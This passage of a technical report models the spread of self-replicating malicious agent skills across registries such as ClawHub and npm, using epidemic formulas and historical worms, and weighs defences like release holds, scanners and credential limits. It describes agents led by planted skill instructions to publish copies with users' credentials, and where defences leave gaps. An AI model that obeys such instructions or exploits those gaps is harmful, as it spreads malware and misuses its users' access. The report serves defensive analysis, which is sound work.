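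New listings give a worm some advantages over hijacked skills. An agent can create many listings, but it can hijack only the skills its user already has. Someone searching for a skill by name could also easily install a worm's listing by mistake. Jia and colleagues found that 59% of skills share their name with at least one other skill, and that skills with the same name nearly always differ in content.

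People may also take longer to notice a malicious new listing, because it has no established users who know how it should behave. The Paperclip clones on skills.sh lasted far longer than the infected version of keyv, though perhaps partly because more researchers watch npm.

### Paths outside the registry

A registry operator can block only the spread that passes through its own service. Skills can also spread through chat channels that agents share and public repositories that users copy from. The same skill can appear in several registries, some of which are mainly indexes of files stored elsewhere. Removing a skill from SkillsMP's index, for example, doesn't delete the file on GitHub.

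Jia and colleagues found a known malicious skill that had outlived its original listing. Security companies had reported clawhub1 and a similarly named skill under one ClawHub account, but copies remained in another developer's GitHub repository, where other skills could lead an agent to them. These skills were trojans, and Jia and colleagues don't report that they copied themselves. A worm could survive in the same way and start spreading again when somebody installed a forgotten copy.

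One agent can reach many others through a chat channel. Wang and Saxena estimate that one compromised agent could start an outbreak in a channel read by ten agents at published success rates for malicious instructions, even with the most resistant model in one benchmark. With ten readers, R exceeds one if more than a tenth of them become infected and post the instructions in turn. Published success rates usually measure only whether an agent obeys, so the true R could be lower. Even so, a channel can connect agents that have no skills in common.

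Skills also connect their users to ordinary package registries. Of the npm packages that Jia and colleagues traced from skills, 72% came in through another skill and did not appear in the first skill's own files. Many install commands don't specify a version, so an agent that follows one might fetch the latest release even if it is infected. Worms have already crossed between ordinary software registries, as when Shai-Hulud 2.0 entered npm from Open VSX.

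Such connections can raise R above one even if each population would be safe by itself, as with Matsuoka's networked and isolated agents. Suppose each of two registries has an R of 0.8, counted in publishing agents. If every infected publisher also uploads copies to the other registry, and these infect another 0.3 publishers there on average, the combined R is 1.1. If the worm instead divided the same number of equally effective copies between the registries, R would stay at 0.8 because the total number of infections would not increase.

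A careful registry can also keep receiving infections from a careless one. Suppose that an infected publisher in the careful registry infects, on average, 0.4 others there and 0.3 in the careless one. An infected publisher in the careless registry infects 1.2 others there and 0.3 in the careful one. The combined R is 1.3, and after a few generations a quarter of new infections are in the careful registry, even though a worm confined to that registry would soon die out. If the careful registry blocked every copy immediately, it would protect its own users, but R would still be 1.2 in the careless registry.

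## Removal, patching and immunization

Defenders can end an outbreak by reducing how long each infected host spreads the worm, or by making other hosts immune to it. Past worms give some idea of how quickly people do either, and how often they do so incompletely. A registry complicates this because infected listings and stolen credentials can remain after the agent they came from is no longer infected.

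### The critical immunized fraction

Suppose that a share p of hosts is immune before a worm arrives. If the immune hosts are a random selection, the same share of each infected host's attempts fails, and the reproduction number falls from R0 to

R = R0 × (1 − p).

R reaches one when 1 − p equals 1/R0, so the critical immunized fraction is

p = 1 − 1/R0.

The share that must be immunized is 50% for an R0 of 2 and 75% for an R0 of 4. For the most popular listings on ClawHub, which had an R of about 51 in the earlier estimate, it would be 98%. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) gives 95% for measles, which corresponds to an R0 of 20.

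The formula assumes complete immunity. If a protection works only with probability e, the share of hosts that need it rises to (1 − 1/R0)/e. If it works 60% of the time, 83% of hosts would need it at an R0 of 2. At an R0 of 4 the formula gives 125%, so even protecting every host would not be enough to stop the spread.

If defenders reach the critical fraction of protected hosts in the middle of an outbreak, the number of infected hosts starts to fall, but those hosts go on infecting others for a while. If defenders protect the best-connected hosts last, they need to protect a larger fraction than the formula gives.

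### How quickly people patched Code Red

At 1.8 new infections per hour, a server that stayed infected with Code Red for a day would have infected about 43 others if none had been immune. Stopping the spread would therefore have required patching about 98% of vulnerable servers.

Moore and colleagues' Code Red study tested 10,000 of the infected addresses every day from 24 July 2001, five days after the main outbreak. When the worm resumed on 1 August, only 32% of the machines had the patch, despite heavy news coverage of its expected return. The share then rose to 64%, which would still leave an R of about 15 with an R0 of 43. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) report in *Internet Quarantine* that most hosts took sixteen days to close the flaw and that thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks.

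People do respond to an outbreak while it is going on, though, and the logistic model ignores this. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, proposed a two-factor model. In their model, owners clean infected machines and protect susceptible ones, and the worm also slows down because its own traffic congests the network. With J for the number of hosts infected so far, including those since cleaned, the equations are

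dS/dt = −β(t) × I × S/N − μ × J × S/N,

dI/dt = β(t) × I × S/N − γ × I.

The μ term represents awareness. The more machines the worm has infected, the faster the owners of clean machines protect them. The infection rate β(t) falls as the number of infected machines rises.

This model reproduces the decline in Code Red's activity during the last hours of 19 July, which the logistic model can't. It also implies that the worm had infected only about 60% of susceptible servers by 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues thought it had reached nearly all of them. But Zou and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match that day's data, so the good fit is weak evidence for the model's details. They also treated every machine that became inactive as permanently removed, although some had only restarted and could be reinfected.

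A skill worm would cause little congestion, so that part of the model probably doesn't apply. Awareness could help more than it did with Code Red, since a worm with a generation time of days leaves people time to read a warning.

### Blocking a worm while it spreads

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable machines to find how fast an automatic defence would have to act. They assumed that every clean machine received each warning at once. Blocking the addresses of infected machines kept infections to 1% of machines over 24 hours if each address was blocked within 20 minutes. Filtering out any traffic that contained the worm's code achieved the same result if it began within two hours.

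The 20-minute limit is the R = 1 threshold, because in the simulation an infected machine initially infected about three others per hour, or one every 20 minutes. Address blocking has to meet this limit for every newly infected machine, whereas a content filter can block all copies using a signature taken from one.

Taking down infected listings one at a time resembles address blocking, and it requires keeping the average listing lifetime below the threshold for as long as the worm is active. Rejecting every upload that matches a known copy resembles content filtering, and would work against a skill that uploads its files unchanged. But if agents rewrote the skill each time, each copy might need its own signature. Moore and colleagues note that content filtering then does no better than address blocking.

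A fast worm can spread through small gaps in filtering. In one simulation, the 100 largest networks filtered traffic on about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines. A worm ten times as fast as Code Red still infected at least 18% of machines, however quickly the filters reacted. A blocklist that covers one skill registry but not the repositories and chat channels around it also leaves gaps, although they would help a slower worm less.

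### Conficker after the patch

Microsoft had just released a patch when Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then the attackers had also released a version that spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords, which the patch did not prevent.

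Security companies and researchers soon took control of the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. The attackers eventually abandoned the worm, yet nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate, removing 99% of them takes almost ten years.

This is partly because Conficker turned off Windows updates and blocked access to security websites. Cleaning a machine also did not protect it from reinfection. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, published a "vaccination" tool after organizations reported that cleaned computers had caught the worm again when they restarted. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after clean-up.

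Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster there. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of the Windows versions the worm could infect, so much of the decline may have come from people replacing old computers.

Forgotten agents could carry an infected skill for as long as forgotten machines have carried Conficker. They would be less dangerous than those machines if their login tokens had expired, because they could no longer publish.

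### Choosing whom to immunize

The critical fraction applies when defenders choose hosts at random. In a network where a few hosts have most of the links, defenders need to protect far fewer hosts if they choose these hubs, but the hubs are hard to find. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* notes that immunization strategies generally work better when they use more information about the whole network, and that defenders usually lack this information.

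Cohen and colleagues proposed acquaintance immunization to get around this problem. Defenders pick a host at random, then pick one of its contacts at random and immunize that contact. They don't need a map of the network, because well-connected hosts are contacts of many others and so are picked more often. In the most uneven network of the previous section, where 99% of hosts have four links and 1% have 204, each 204-link hub is 51 times as likely to be picked as an ordinary host.

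The table compares the strategies in that network and in scale-free networks with an exponent between two and three. For the first, it uses the degree formula and an R of 3.6.

| Hosts to immunize | Share needed, network with 1% hubs | Share needed, scale-free networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random hosts | 72% | Nearly 100% |
| Random contacts of random hosts | About 3.4% | About 25% |
| Best-connected hosts | 0.75% | A small fraction |

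The last column is stricter because Cohen and colleagues wanted to stop even an infection that spreads along every link it meets. They found that immunizing only contacts named by at least two hosts further lowers the share that must be immunized. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) also puts the share required for acquaintance immunization at 20–25%, and describes a method that does about as well as targeting hubs while using only local information.

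Leaving protection to individual users is close to choosing at random whom to protect. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* offers this as the reason computer viruses survived for so long after antivirus software could detect them. Users decided for themselves when to scan and update, so the software protected individual users but did not eradicate the viruses.

In a skill registry, the hubs are the most installed skills and the accounts that publish them. The operator can use download counts to target them directly. On ClawHub, the top 10% of skills receive 47% of downloads. If every listing were equally likely to become infected, making those skills impossible to hijack would lower an R of 2 to about 1.06. Protecting a random 10% would lower it only to 1.8.

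The benefit could be much larger if popular publishers are also the ones whose agents can publish. In the earlier example of casual users and maintainers, R was 7.4, and immunizing the 10% of agents that belong to maintainers would cut it to 0.36. Defenders who chose agents at random would have to immunize 86% to bring R down to about 1. Protection should cover the whole account rather than one skill, because a single login token may be able to change everything its owner has published.

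Acquaintance immunization is more useful where nobody has download counts, for instance when people copy skills from code repositories. A company could ask a random sample of its agents for one installed skill each and first check the accounts that published those skills. Cohen and colleagues expect such reports to be harder to manipulate than people's own estimates of how many contacts they have. An attacker would probably find it harder to influence a random sample of users than to inflate a download counter.

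### Listings, agents and credentials

"Removing" a malicious skill can mean three different actions, each of which changes a different part of the registry formula R = a × m × λ × T × c.

| Act | What it lowers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the listing | T, the listing lifetime | Infected agents and live credentials |
| Cleaning an agent | a or m, if the agent has not finished publishing | Listings already published and credentials already stolen |
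| Revoking credentials | a, or m if the agent has published only some of its copies | Infected listings and infected agents |

Removing listings is usually the quickest measure because the registry can do it alone, but agents that are already infected can publish the skill again. Suppose the registry deletes every infected listing while 200 infected agents are still running, and the skill tries to republish itself the next time each agent uses it. With the numbers from the worked example, ten of those agents have publishing authority and upload a total of 40 new listings, which infect 400 agents before moderators remove them.

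The registry can also release a clean version of a hijacked skill, and agents with automatic updates will then replace the infected files. The update doesn't clean an agent that has stored the attack in its memory, as the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* did, because the registry can't access that memory. The registry also may not know whom to warn, since users can install skills without logging in, whereas internet providers knew which of their customers had Conficker.

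Clean-up has to be thorough to prevent the outbreak from restarting. In the worked example, a chain that starts from one random infected agent dies out 96% of the time. If defenders overlooked 100 infected agents that had not yet published, the chance that all 100 chains die out would be only about 2%.

A stolen credential that still works can restart an outbreak even if no infected agent remains. The Paperclip clones sent publishing tokens to their attacker, who could have used them from any computer to publish another infected listing. That listing would count as a new introduction rather than as part of R.

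Revoking a credential without cleaning the agent is also unreliable, because the agent regains its access as soon as the user logs in again. Disconnecting the machine first, revoking its credentials from another machine, and logging in again only after the clean-up is safer. Disconnecting it also helps against worms like those on npm that could delete files when a credential is revoked.

Schneier's *Internet Quarantines* discusses a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft for internet providers to disconnect infected computers, clean and update them, and then reconnect them. A registry could similarly suspend an account that had published an infected skill until its owner had cleaned the agent. This would lower *a* immediately, even if the owner took weeks to respond.

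### What a patch would be

The patch for Code Red fixed one programming error. A self-publishing skill might not need such an error to spread, because agents are supposed to follow a skill's instructions. A model that ignored every SKILL.md would be immune but could not use skills, so developers would have to make agents refuse some instructions or prevent agents from carrying them out.

Updating the model to recognize and refuse requests to publish copies would lower conversion. A company that hosts a model can switch many users to a new version within hours, far faster than administrators patched Code Red. But people who run a model on their own hardware or have chosen to stay on an older version don't get the update.

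The update would also protect agents only partially. To stop the spread at an R0 of 2, it would have to block half of infections if every agent had it, or all infections in updated agents if only half had it. The protection might not last, since an attacker could adapt the skill to the updated model.

Another option is to change a default in the software around the model, for example so that it asks the user before publishing anything to a registry. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so it could work almost every time on machines that have it. It won't protect everyone, since some users will keep old software or turn the prompt off. The Conficker study supports relying on defaults, ranking automatic updates and unattended clean-up among the strongest tools available. With skills, though, automatic updates can deliver the worm as well as the fix, so it makes sense to treat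 updates to the agent software differently from updates to third-party skills.

A blocklist is the fastest option but also the narrowest, because it stops only skills that somebody has already identified. ClawHub's scanners can't reliably catch the rest. Xiong and Zhang conclude that neither a single scanner nor a majority vote of all three can replace human judgment. The best scanner flagged 61% of the skills that reviewers thought needed attention. If it also caught 61% of a worm's listings immediately, an R of 2 would fall to 0.78. But when all copies are identical, a scanner is likely to flag either all of them or none, so 61% would be closer to the chance of stopping a given worm than to the share of its listings caught.

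### Diversity as partial immunity

An instruction that works on one model may work less well on another, as the *AgentWorm* and *EVOMAL* experiments showed. A population of agents that run on different models is therefore partly immune to any one worm.

How much model diversity helps depends on how many agents use each model. Suppose that a worm converts 80% of agents that use one model and 10% of agents that use another. With the other factors as in the worked example, R is four times the average conversion rate. If every agent uses the more susceptible model, R is 3.2. If the market is split equally between the two models, R is 1.8, so the worm spreads more slowly but still spreads. R falls below one only when fewer than about 21% of agents use the more susceptible model.

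The calculation assumes that users of both models install the same skills. If users of the susceptible model mostly install from each other, the worm can keep spreading among them even when they are a small minority. An attacker could also test a skill on several models before publishing it.

Differences in other software can also limit a worm's spread. The npm worm ChainDrop could spread through the registry only from Linux and macOS, so Windows machines couldn't pass it on that way. The shared skill format weakens this protection because it lets one folder run in many agents. A skill's scripts still depend on the operating system, but its written instructions mostly don't.

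### Counter-worms

In August 2003, a worm called Nachi, or Welchia, entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the earlier worm Blaster. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and then looked for more computers to infect. A post in *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a discussion on a mailing list for network operators, describes Nachi as replacing Blaster. So a counter-worm can displace its target, at least on some machines.

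Welchia was nevertheless a poor remedy. Its search for targets flooded networks with traffic, and it restarted computers without their owners' consent. Any counter-worm changes other people's machines without permission, which is illegal in many countries whatever its author intends. Nobody can test it on every system it will reach or recall it if it has a bug, and administrators have to treat it as an attack until they learn otherwise.

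Displacement can also be temporary. CodeRedII displaced Code Red on many machines in 2001, but when CodeRedII stopped spreading, as programmed, Code Red came back.

A more recent case is Mozi, a worm that infects routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023, somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent infected devices an update that removed the worm and installed itself instead. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still found about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, not far below estimates from before the update. The average infection lasted only about two days, so Mozi must have been infecting roughly 6,000 devices a day to keep its numbers steady. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that many old devices remain unpatched or that people keep connecting new vulnerable ones. If old devices remain unpatched, removing the worm has little lasting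 effect because they can be infected again, much as in an SIS model.

To spread by itself, a counter-skill would need agents that obey instructions to publish and credentials that let them do so, which are the weaknesses defenders are trying to close. It would also add unrequested listings for moderators to sort through. A registry operator can instead remove listings, suspend accounts and release clean versions without infecting any agents.

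## Registry rules that lower the reproduction number

A registry operator decides who can publish, how soon a release becomes available and how long it stays up. Each decision changes a different factor in the formula R = a × m × λ × T × c. The rules also differ in how they burden honest publishers and how they fail. Most of the evidence comes from npm, whose owner, GitHub, has tightened its rules repeatedly since the first Shai-Hulud outbreak.

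| Change at npm | Status in early December 2026 | Factor it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing from a build service without a stored token | Optional since July 2025 | a |
| Approval of each release by a person | Optional since May 2026 | a |
| Installer scripts off by default | In npm version 12, since July 2026 | c |
| Three-day wait in Dependabot, GitHub's update tool | Default since July 2026 | λ |
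| Scan before a release becomes available | Automatic since July 2026 | m |
| End of direct publishing with tokens that skip the second login step | Planned for January 2027 | a |

The change to installer scripts has no direct equivalent for skills, because nothing runs when an agent installs one, but it shows how slowly a safer default can take effect. Version 12 came out on 8 July, according to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026). ChainDrop appeared less than four weeks later, when anyone who had not yet updated still had the old default.

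### Confirming each release

Registries can most directly lower a, the chance that an infected agent publishes, by requiring a person to confirm every release on a device the agent can't operate. In the worked example, where R is 2, owners would have to reject more than half of the releases they didn't start to bring R below 1. If they approved 30% of them out of habit, R would be 0.6. In the example where maintainers have the popular listings and R is 7.4, the same approval rate would leave R at 2.2.

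Requiring owners to confirm each release doesn't stop a copy that travels inside a release they want to make. If an infected agent altered its user's other skills, the user might approve the next release without noticing the change. The worm would spread more slowly, because each generation would have to wait for somebody to publish, but R might hardly change. Showing owners the changes since the last version would help those who read them.

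npm's form of confirmation is staged publishing, which GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) announced as a review period before packages go live. An automated system can upload a new version, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. GitHub made this optional, and GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes it as working with existing packages. A skill registry with the same limit would protect the users of popular skills but leave a worm free to create new listings. Even if those listings got only the median number of installs on ClawHub, R would still be about 1.2.

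Since September, npm has also offered tokens that can submit a version for approval but can't publish it. They can still make other changes, such as moving a label like "latest" to a different published version. They are optional, and older tokens that skip the second login step, the kind ChainDrop used to spread, can publish directly until npm's planned cutoff in January 2027.

Confirmation is hardest on teams that release automatically, since someone has to be available to confirm each release. Gooding (2025), in *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan*, reports that GitHub added timelines and phased enforcement within days of asking maintainers for comments. Phasing gives publishers time to adapt, but it also lets them keep publishing the old way meanwhile.

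### Credentials that expire or cover less

After Shai-Hulud, GitHub also planned to shorten the lifetimes of publishing tokens and retire the oldest type of token (Decipher, 2025). Suppose a user logs in to publish once every ten days and each login lasts one day. A worm that tried only once would find a working login about 10% of the time, so *a* would fall to a tenth. But an agent rereads a skill whenever it uses it, so the worm might get another chance after the next login. Expiry would then delay the spread more than it reduced R.

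Narrower credentials lower m, the number of listings an agent can infect. If a token could change only one skill, m in the worked example would fall from four to one and R from 2 to 0.5. The rule would matter most for accounts like the one in the AntV wave, which maintained 547 packages. But owners would have more tokens to manage, and those who find that tedious may put them all on the same machine.

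Trusted publishing removes the stored token. When a developer's build service prepares a release, it gets a short-lived token for that run, and npm checks that the run belongs to a repository the owner has approved. A worm on the developer's laptop therefore has no npm token to use. GitHub also notes that if a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, researchers can treat that as a sign of stolen credentials.

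However, anyone who can change the approved repository may be able to publish. ChainDrop began this way when attackers changed keyv's code and the project's own release system published it. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another case from September 2026, in which an attacker used a maintainer's account to change a project's release process. The resulting malicious version was the latest one for almost 36 minutes. The security company CloudSEK found no flaw in npm or GitHub, because the account had permission for every action the attacker took.

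For a skill registry, trusted publishing would therefore lower *a* among agents that hold a registry login but can't change the source repository. It would have little effect on *a* among programming agents that regularly send code to their users' repositories. Requiring separate approval by a person would lower *a* among those agents too.

Registries also need to protect the link between a package and its repository. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm identified an approved repository by name until the first release from that repository. If the owner gave up the name, somebody else could claim it and inherit the right to publish. Since October, npm has cancelled such approvals if no release follows within 48 hours. After the first release, it uses the repository's permanent identity instead of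 its name.

### Verified publishers and daily limits

Verifying publishers' identities would make it harder for an attacker to start a worm or upload a wave of trojans. It would do much less to stop the worm from spreading, because the later copies come from the accounts of real people who would pass the check. ClawHub's minimum account age has the same weakness. Verification lowers *a* only if it prevents many users from publishing, including honest newcomers.

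Other account checks also apply mainly to the start of an outbreak. According to GitHub, since June 2026 npm has made important accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. This gives the owner time to recover a hijacked account. A worm that publishes through an existing login doesn't need to do either, so it would not trigger the restriction.

A limit on releases per account per day would be more useful against a worm. In the AntV wave, attackers released 637 malicious versions in 22 minutes, far more than a person would normally publish by hand. But a daily limit doesn't cap the total. If an account may publish one listing a day, an infected agent in the worked example takes three days to publish all four of its listings, and R is still 2 unless somebody intervenes. If moderators suspend infected accounts at a constant rate, and suspension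 takes two days on average, each account publishes an average of about 2.2 listings and R falls to 1.1.

Most publishers would hardly notice such a limit. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings by 2,392 publishers on ClawHub and SkillsMP. The median publisher had one listing in the sample and only 19 had more than 20, although some must have had others outside it. The limit would burden the few people with large collections, but a registry should be most reluctant to exempt them, because a worm could infect the most listings through their accounts.

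### How long a release hold should be

A release hold is a waiting period between the publication of a version and its first automatic installation. If it also covers installs by hand, it shortens the time that an infected version is available to anyone. Suppose that moderators find infected listings at a constant rate, after T days on average. The chance that a listing survives a hold of h days is

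e^(−h/T).

A constant rate means that a listing that has survived so far can still expect to last another T days. A hold therefore multiplies the expected exposure, and with it R, by e^(−h/T). With T = 2, a three-day hold leaves e^(−1.5), or about 22%, and an R of 2 falls to 0.45. To bring R below one, the hold has to last longer than

h = T × ln R.

For T = 2, that is 1.4 days when R is 2 and about eight days when R is 51, the earlier estimate for ClawHub's most popular listings. The multiplier also applies to updates, because it is the chance that an infected version survives until anyone can install it.

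Even a hold that leaves R above one slows the worm. At an R of 7.4 and a generation time of two days, infections double about every 17 hours. A three-day hold would lower R to 1.65 and lengthen the generation time to about five days, so infections would double about once a week.

The effect of a hold depends on T, though. The malicious instructions in the Paperclip clones on skills.sh stayed up for about 22 days. With that T, a three-day hold would leave 87% of the exposure. In the worked example with a 22-day listing lifetime, it would reduce R only from 22 to 19, and bringing R below one would take a 68-day hold.

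A serious objection is that a hold by itself only delays an outbreak by three days. If moderators learn about infected skills only from victims' complaints, they will receive none during the hold because nobody has installed the skill.

Scanners and researchers can discover a malicious release before it has any victims. In the TanStack wave, two security companies detected the malicious npm packages within six minutes. If a share f of all discoveries in the model would happen without any victims, the hold multiplies R by e^(−f × h/T). With T = 2 and a three-day hold, an R of 2 falls to 0.94 if f is one half, but stays at 2 if f is zero. A registry that introduces a hold therefore has to give researchers access to new releases before users can install them.

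GitHub introduced a three-day wait in Dependabot to give warnings time to surface. This is a weaker version of a hold, since it applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes. People who install new versions immediately may still discover problems before those who wait. If all users waited, that source of warnings would disappear.

The main drawback of a hold is that it also delays fixes. Dependabot makes an exception for security updates, which it proposes immediately. A skill registry could do the same, but someone other than the publisher should decide which updates qualify, because an infected account could mark its own release as urgent.

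npm's scan of new releases, which GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced, also works as a hold, though one of only minutes. If researchers found infected versions after 100 minutes on average, about as long as keyv's stayed up, a 15-minute delay would leave 86% of the exposure. Almost all the benefit has to come from what the scanner catches.

### What scanners catch

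A scanner that blocks a share s of infected copies before anyone can install them multiplies R by 1 − s. Scanners can catch most malicious skills in tests, but they also flag many harmless ones. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that traces how a skill's written instructions and scripts work together. They tested it on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. Averaged over five language models, it caught 95.2% of the malicious skills, and 80.2% of its warnings were correct. These figures imply that it flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless skills.

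In a real registry, most warnings would be false because malicious skills are rare. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 on ClawHub, or 0.9%. If the test rates applied to all of them, only about one warning in 27 would be correct. The share of correct warnings could be higher, since some malicious skills may have escaped confirmation and the harmless skills in the test may have been unusually hard to judge.

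The size of the registry determines whether people can check that many warnings. ClawHub added roughly 200 listings a day in early summer, which would produce about 50 warnings. A small team could read those, although new versions of existing skills would add to the work. npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, and GitHub points out that a false-positive rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. GitHub therefore had a person confirm each detection before acting on it.

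OpenSourceMalware argues that npm's newer five-minute scan is incompatible with that practice, because nobody could review hundreds of detections so quickly. But GitHub says it holds some packages for manual review, so people may still decide the uncertain cases while software blocks the clear ones. Legitimate packages that resemble malware, such as security testing tools, can still be blocked by mistake, so npm requires their maintainers to add a declaration or risk having the packages blocked by default. Skill registries would probably need a similar rule, since Pandey and colleagues found that openly published attack tools made up about a third of the listings with any sign of malicious intent.

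Different methods also find different threats. Pandey and colleagues had one model read each skill's files and another assess what happened when an agent ran the skill in a sandbox. The file review flagged 303 listings as threats and the sandbox test flagged 44, but only 11 listings were flagged by both. When the team repeated 89 scans, 84% gave the same verdict. If every upload gets a fresh scan, a worm that publishes many copies has many chances to pass, so a registry should apply one verdict to all identical files.

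The same scanner seems to miss few threats among the listings it passes. Reviewers read 140 of those listings in full and found no threats, so, with 95% confidence, less than about 2.1% of the passed listings are threats. That still allows for up to about 125 missed threats among the 5,971 listings it passed. Several of the researchers work for the scanner's maker, Metano Labs, and no outside group has evaluated the scanner.

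### Reviewing what a skill can do

Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces also check what a skill can do, regardless of its apparent purpose. In their sample, 397 listings could both reach credentials and send data over the network. A self-publishing skill needs to use a login and a network connection, so it should fall into this group even if its text seems harmless. The group makes up 6% of the sample, so if a marketplace received 200 new listings a day, people would have to read about 13 of them.

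The registry would have to work out these abilities from the files, because only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header declared any tools, and 59% of those declarations understated what the skill could do. The check should also count instructions to use the registry's own publishing tool as access to credentials, even if the skill never handles the login token. Some legitimate skills help people publish, and these would have to go through manual review.

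Checks at publication cannot cover content that arrives later, such as the outside page that AIR changed after its test skill had passed review. Red Hat (2026) describes the same gap for plug-ins that connect an agent to an outside server. The server's operator can change what the server returns without changing the plug-in's files, so no new review takes place.

Many skills depend on outside content that could change. Of the 2,871 listings that declared a dependency in Pandey and colleagues' sample, 99% left at least one without a fixed version, and 75 depended on a host that someone else might be able to take over. A registry could require authors to include all instructions in the listing and fix the version of every package. Skills that consult live documentation would need an exception, but a scanner may not be able to tell documentation from instructions.

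### Pinning, signing and public logs

Pinning means an agent keeps using one exact version until somebody chooses another. It lowers λ, the rate of infected installs, by stopping automatic updates. If a skill with thousands of users is hijacked, pinning could prevent almost all of the first wave of infections. It doesn't protect users who choose the infected version themselves, and it also stops fixes from arriving automatically.

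The agent software has to enforce the pin. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw in which four major coding agents accepted pinned plug-ins without checking that the installed code matched the pinned version.

A digital signature shows that a release came from the holder of a particular key and has not been altered since. Provenance records where a build service made the release and from which source. Both stop an outsider who has no access to the publisher's systems. But a self-publishing skill uses the victim's own access, so its copies could carry valid signatures. Provenance also doesn't show whether the source was honest, as CloudSEK notes, and the malicious version in the September npm case had valid provenance.

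Provenance still helps people investigate and clean up. The record of that release remains in a public transparency log, where entries can be added but not removed unnoticed, and it identifies the attacker's code change. A similar log for a skill registry wouldn't itself block releases, but owners could get an alert whenever one appeared under their name, which would shorten T if they responded.

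A log would also help researchers estimate R. If each entry recorded a fingerprint of the files and the time of release, researchers could see the order in which copies appeared. To work out who infected whom, they would also need to know which skills each publisher had installed.

### Finding copies of a known skill

Clone detection, which rejects uploads that match a known infected skill, could reduce m to zero for all later identical copies. After the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, npm blocked uploads that contained known signs of the worm, as Decipher reported. But a registry has to keep recognizing old files, and npm missed one in the September recurrence.

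A registry could also look for copies before anyone knows that a skill is malicious. If the same new text suddenly appeared under many unrelated accounts, the registry could hold further copies for review. In the worked example, each publishing agent leads to about 40 infected agents. If the registry blocked all further copies once ten accounts had published the skill, roughly 400 agents might still become infected, but the worm would have no new listings to spread from.

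Honest authors also copy each other's skills, so a rule that rejected every near-duplicate would block many legitimate submissions. It works better to have a person quickly check near-duplicates, especially when the new files contain instructions to publish.

### Removal from users' machines and shared alerts

A registry could reach copies already installed by publishing a list of withdrawn skills and having agents check it before using any skill. Users would not need to log in, because their agents would fetch the list themselves.

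The list would lower c by preventing some installed copies from ever running. Suppose agents first use a new skill an average of three days after installing it, and moderators find it after an average of two. If both happen at constant rates, moderators withdraw the skill before an agent first uses it in 60% of cases, and an R of 2 falls to 0.8. But if people install skills for a task they are about to do, nearly all agents will have read the instructions before the withdrawal. The list also lets its operator disable software on other people's machines, so a mistaken entry could interrupt many users' work at once.

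Registries could share these lists. In the earlier example of a careful and a careless registry, an alert would help only if the careless one acted on it. The alert should identify files by fingerprint, since most skills share their name with another skill.

Shared databases of malicious software packages already exist, but somebody has to add each case. Mascellino reports that neither GitHub's database nor OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, had an entry for the September release on npm when CloudSEK published its report 11 days later, so a registry that relied on them would have missed it. Faster automatic alerts would reduce this delay but could spread one scanner's false alarm to every registry.

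### What skill registries enforce now

The open skill registries put few obstacles in the way of publication, and their checks differ mainly in when they take place.

| Registry | Who can add a skill | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough | Scanners and moderators can withdraw a release |
| SkillsMP | It collects skills from public GitHub repositories | Automated scan at installation |
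| skills.sh | Authors of skills in public repositories | Outside companies' scan results beside the listing |
| Vendors' marketplaces | People who can change the catalogue | Review of a plug-in, with the reviewed version pinned |

ClawHub and SkillsMP differ less in practice than the table might suggest. Pandey and colleagues found no documented requirement that skills be reviewed before publication on ClawHub. On SkillsMP, a scan at installation can reduce λ for users who install through the site, but not for those who copy the skill from GitHub.

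On skills.sh, some checks only inform the user. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *ccpi-marketplace* (2026) gives one skill a warning partly because the skill tells agents to add another marketplace and install plug-ins from it. The warning helps a person who reads the page before installing, but an agent that installs the skill by name may never see it.

These checks have no clear effect on how many harmful skills reach users. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 6.6% of SkillsMP listings and 3.6% of ClawHub listings showed some sign of malicious intent, even though SkillsMP is the one with the documented scan. These figures can't be used to rank the registries, because the team chose the two samples differently and ClawHub's rate was 6.3% before they added more listings. The figures also cover skills that are already public, so they wouldn't show the effect of a scan at installation.

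The vendors' own marketplaces have the strongest restriction, because installing a plug-in doesn't give anyone the right to change the catalogue. The value of a would therefore be zero there for most infected agents, except those of people who maintain the catalogue or who maintain a plug-in that updates without a new review. These marketplaces have a smaller selection, and new plug-ins must wait for approval, which is one reason people also use open registries. An agent that installs from both can still catch a worm from the open registry, whatever rules the vendor enforces.

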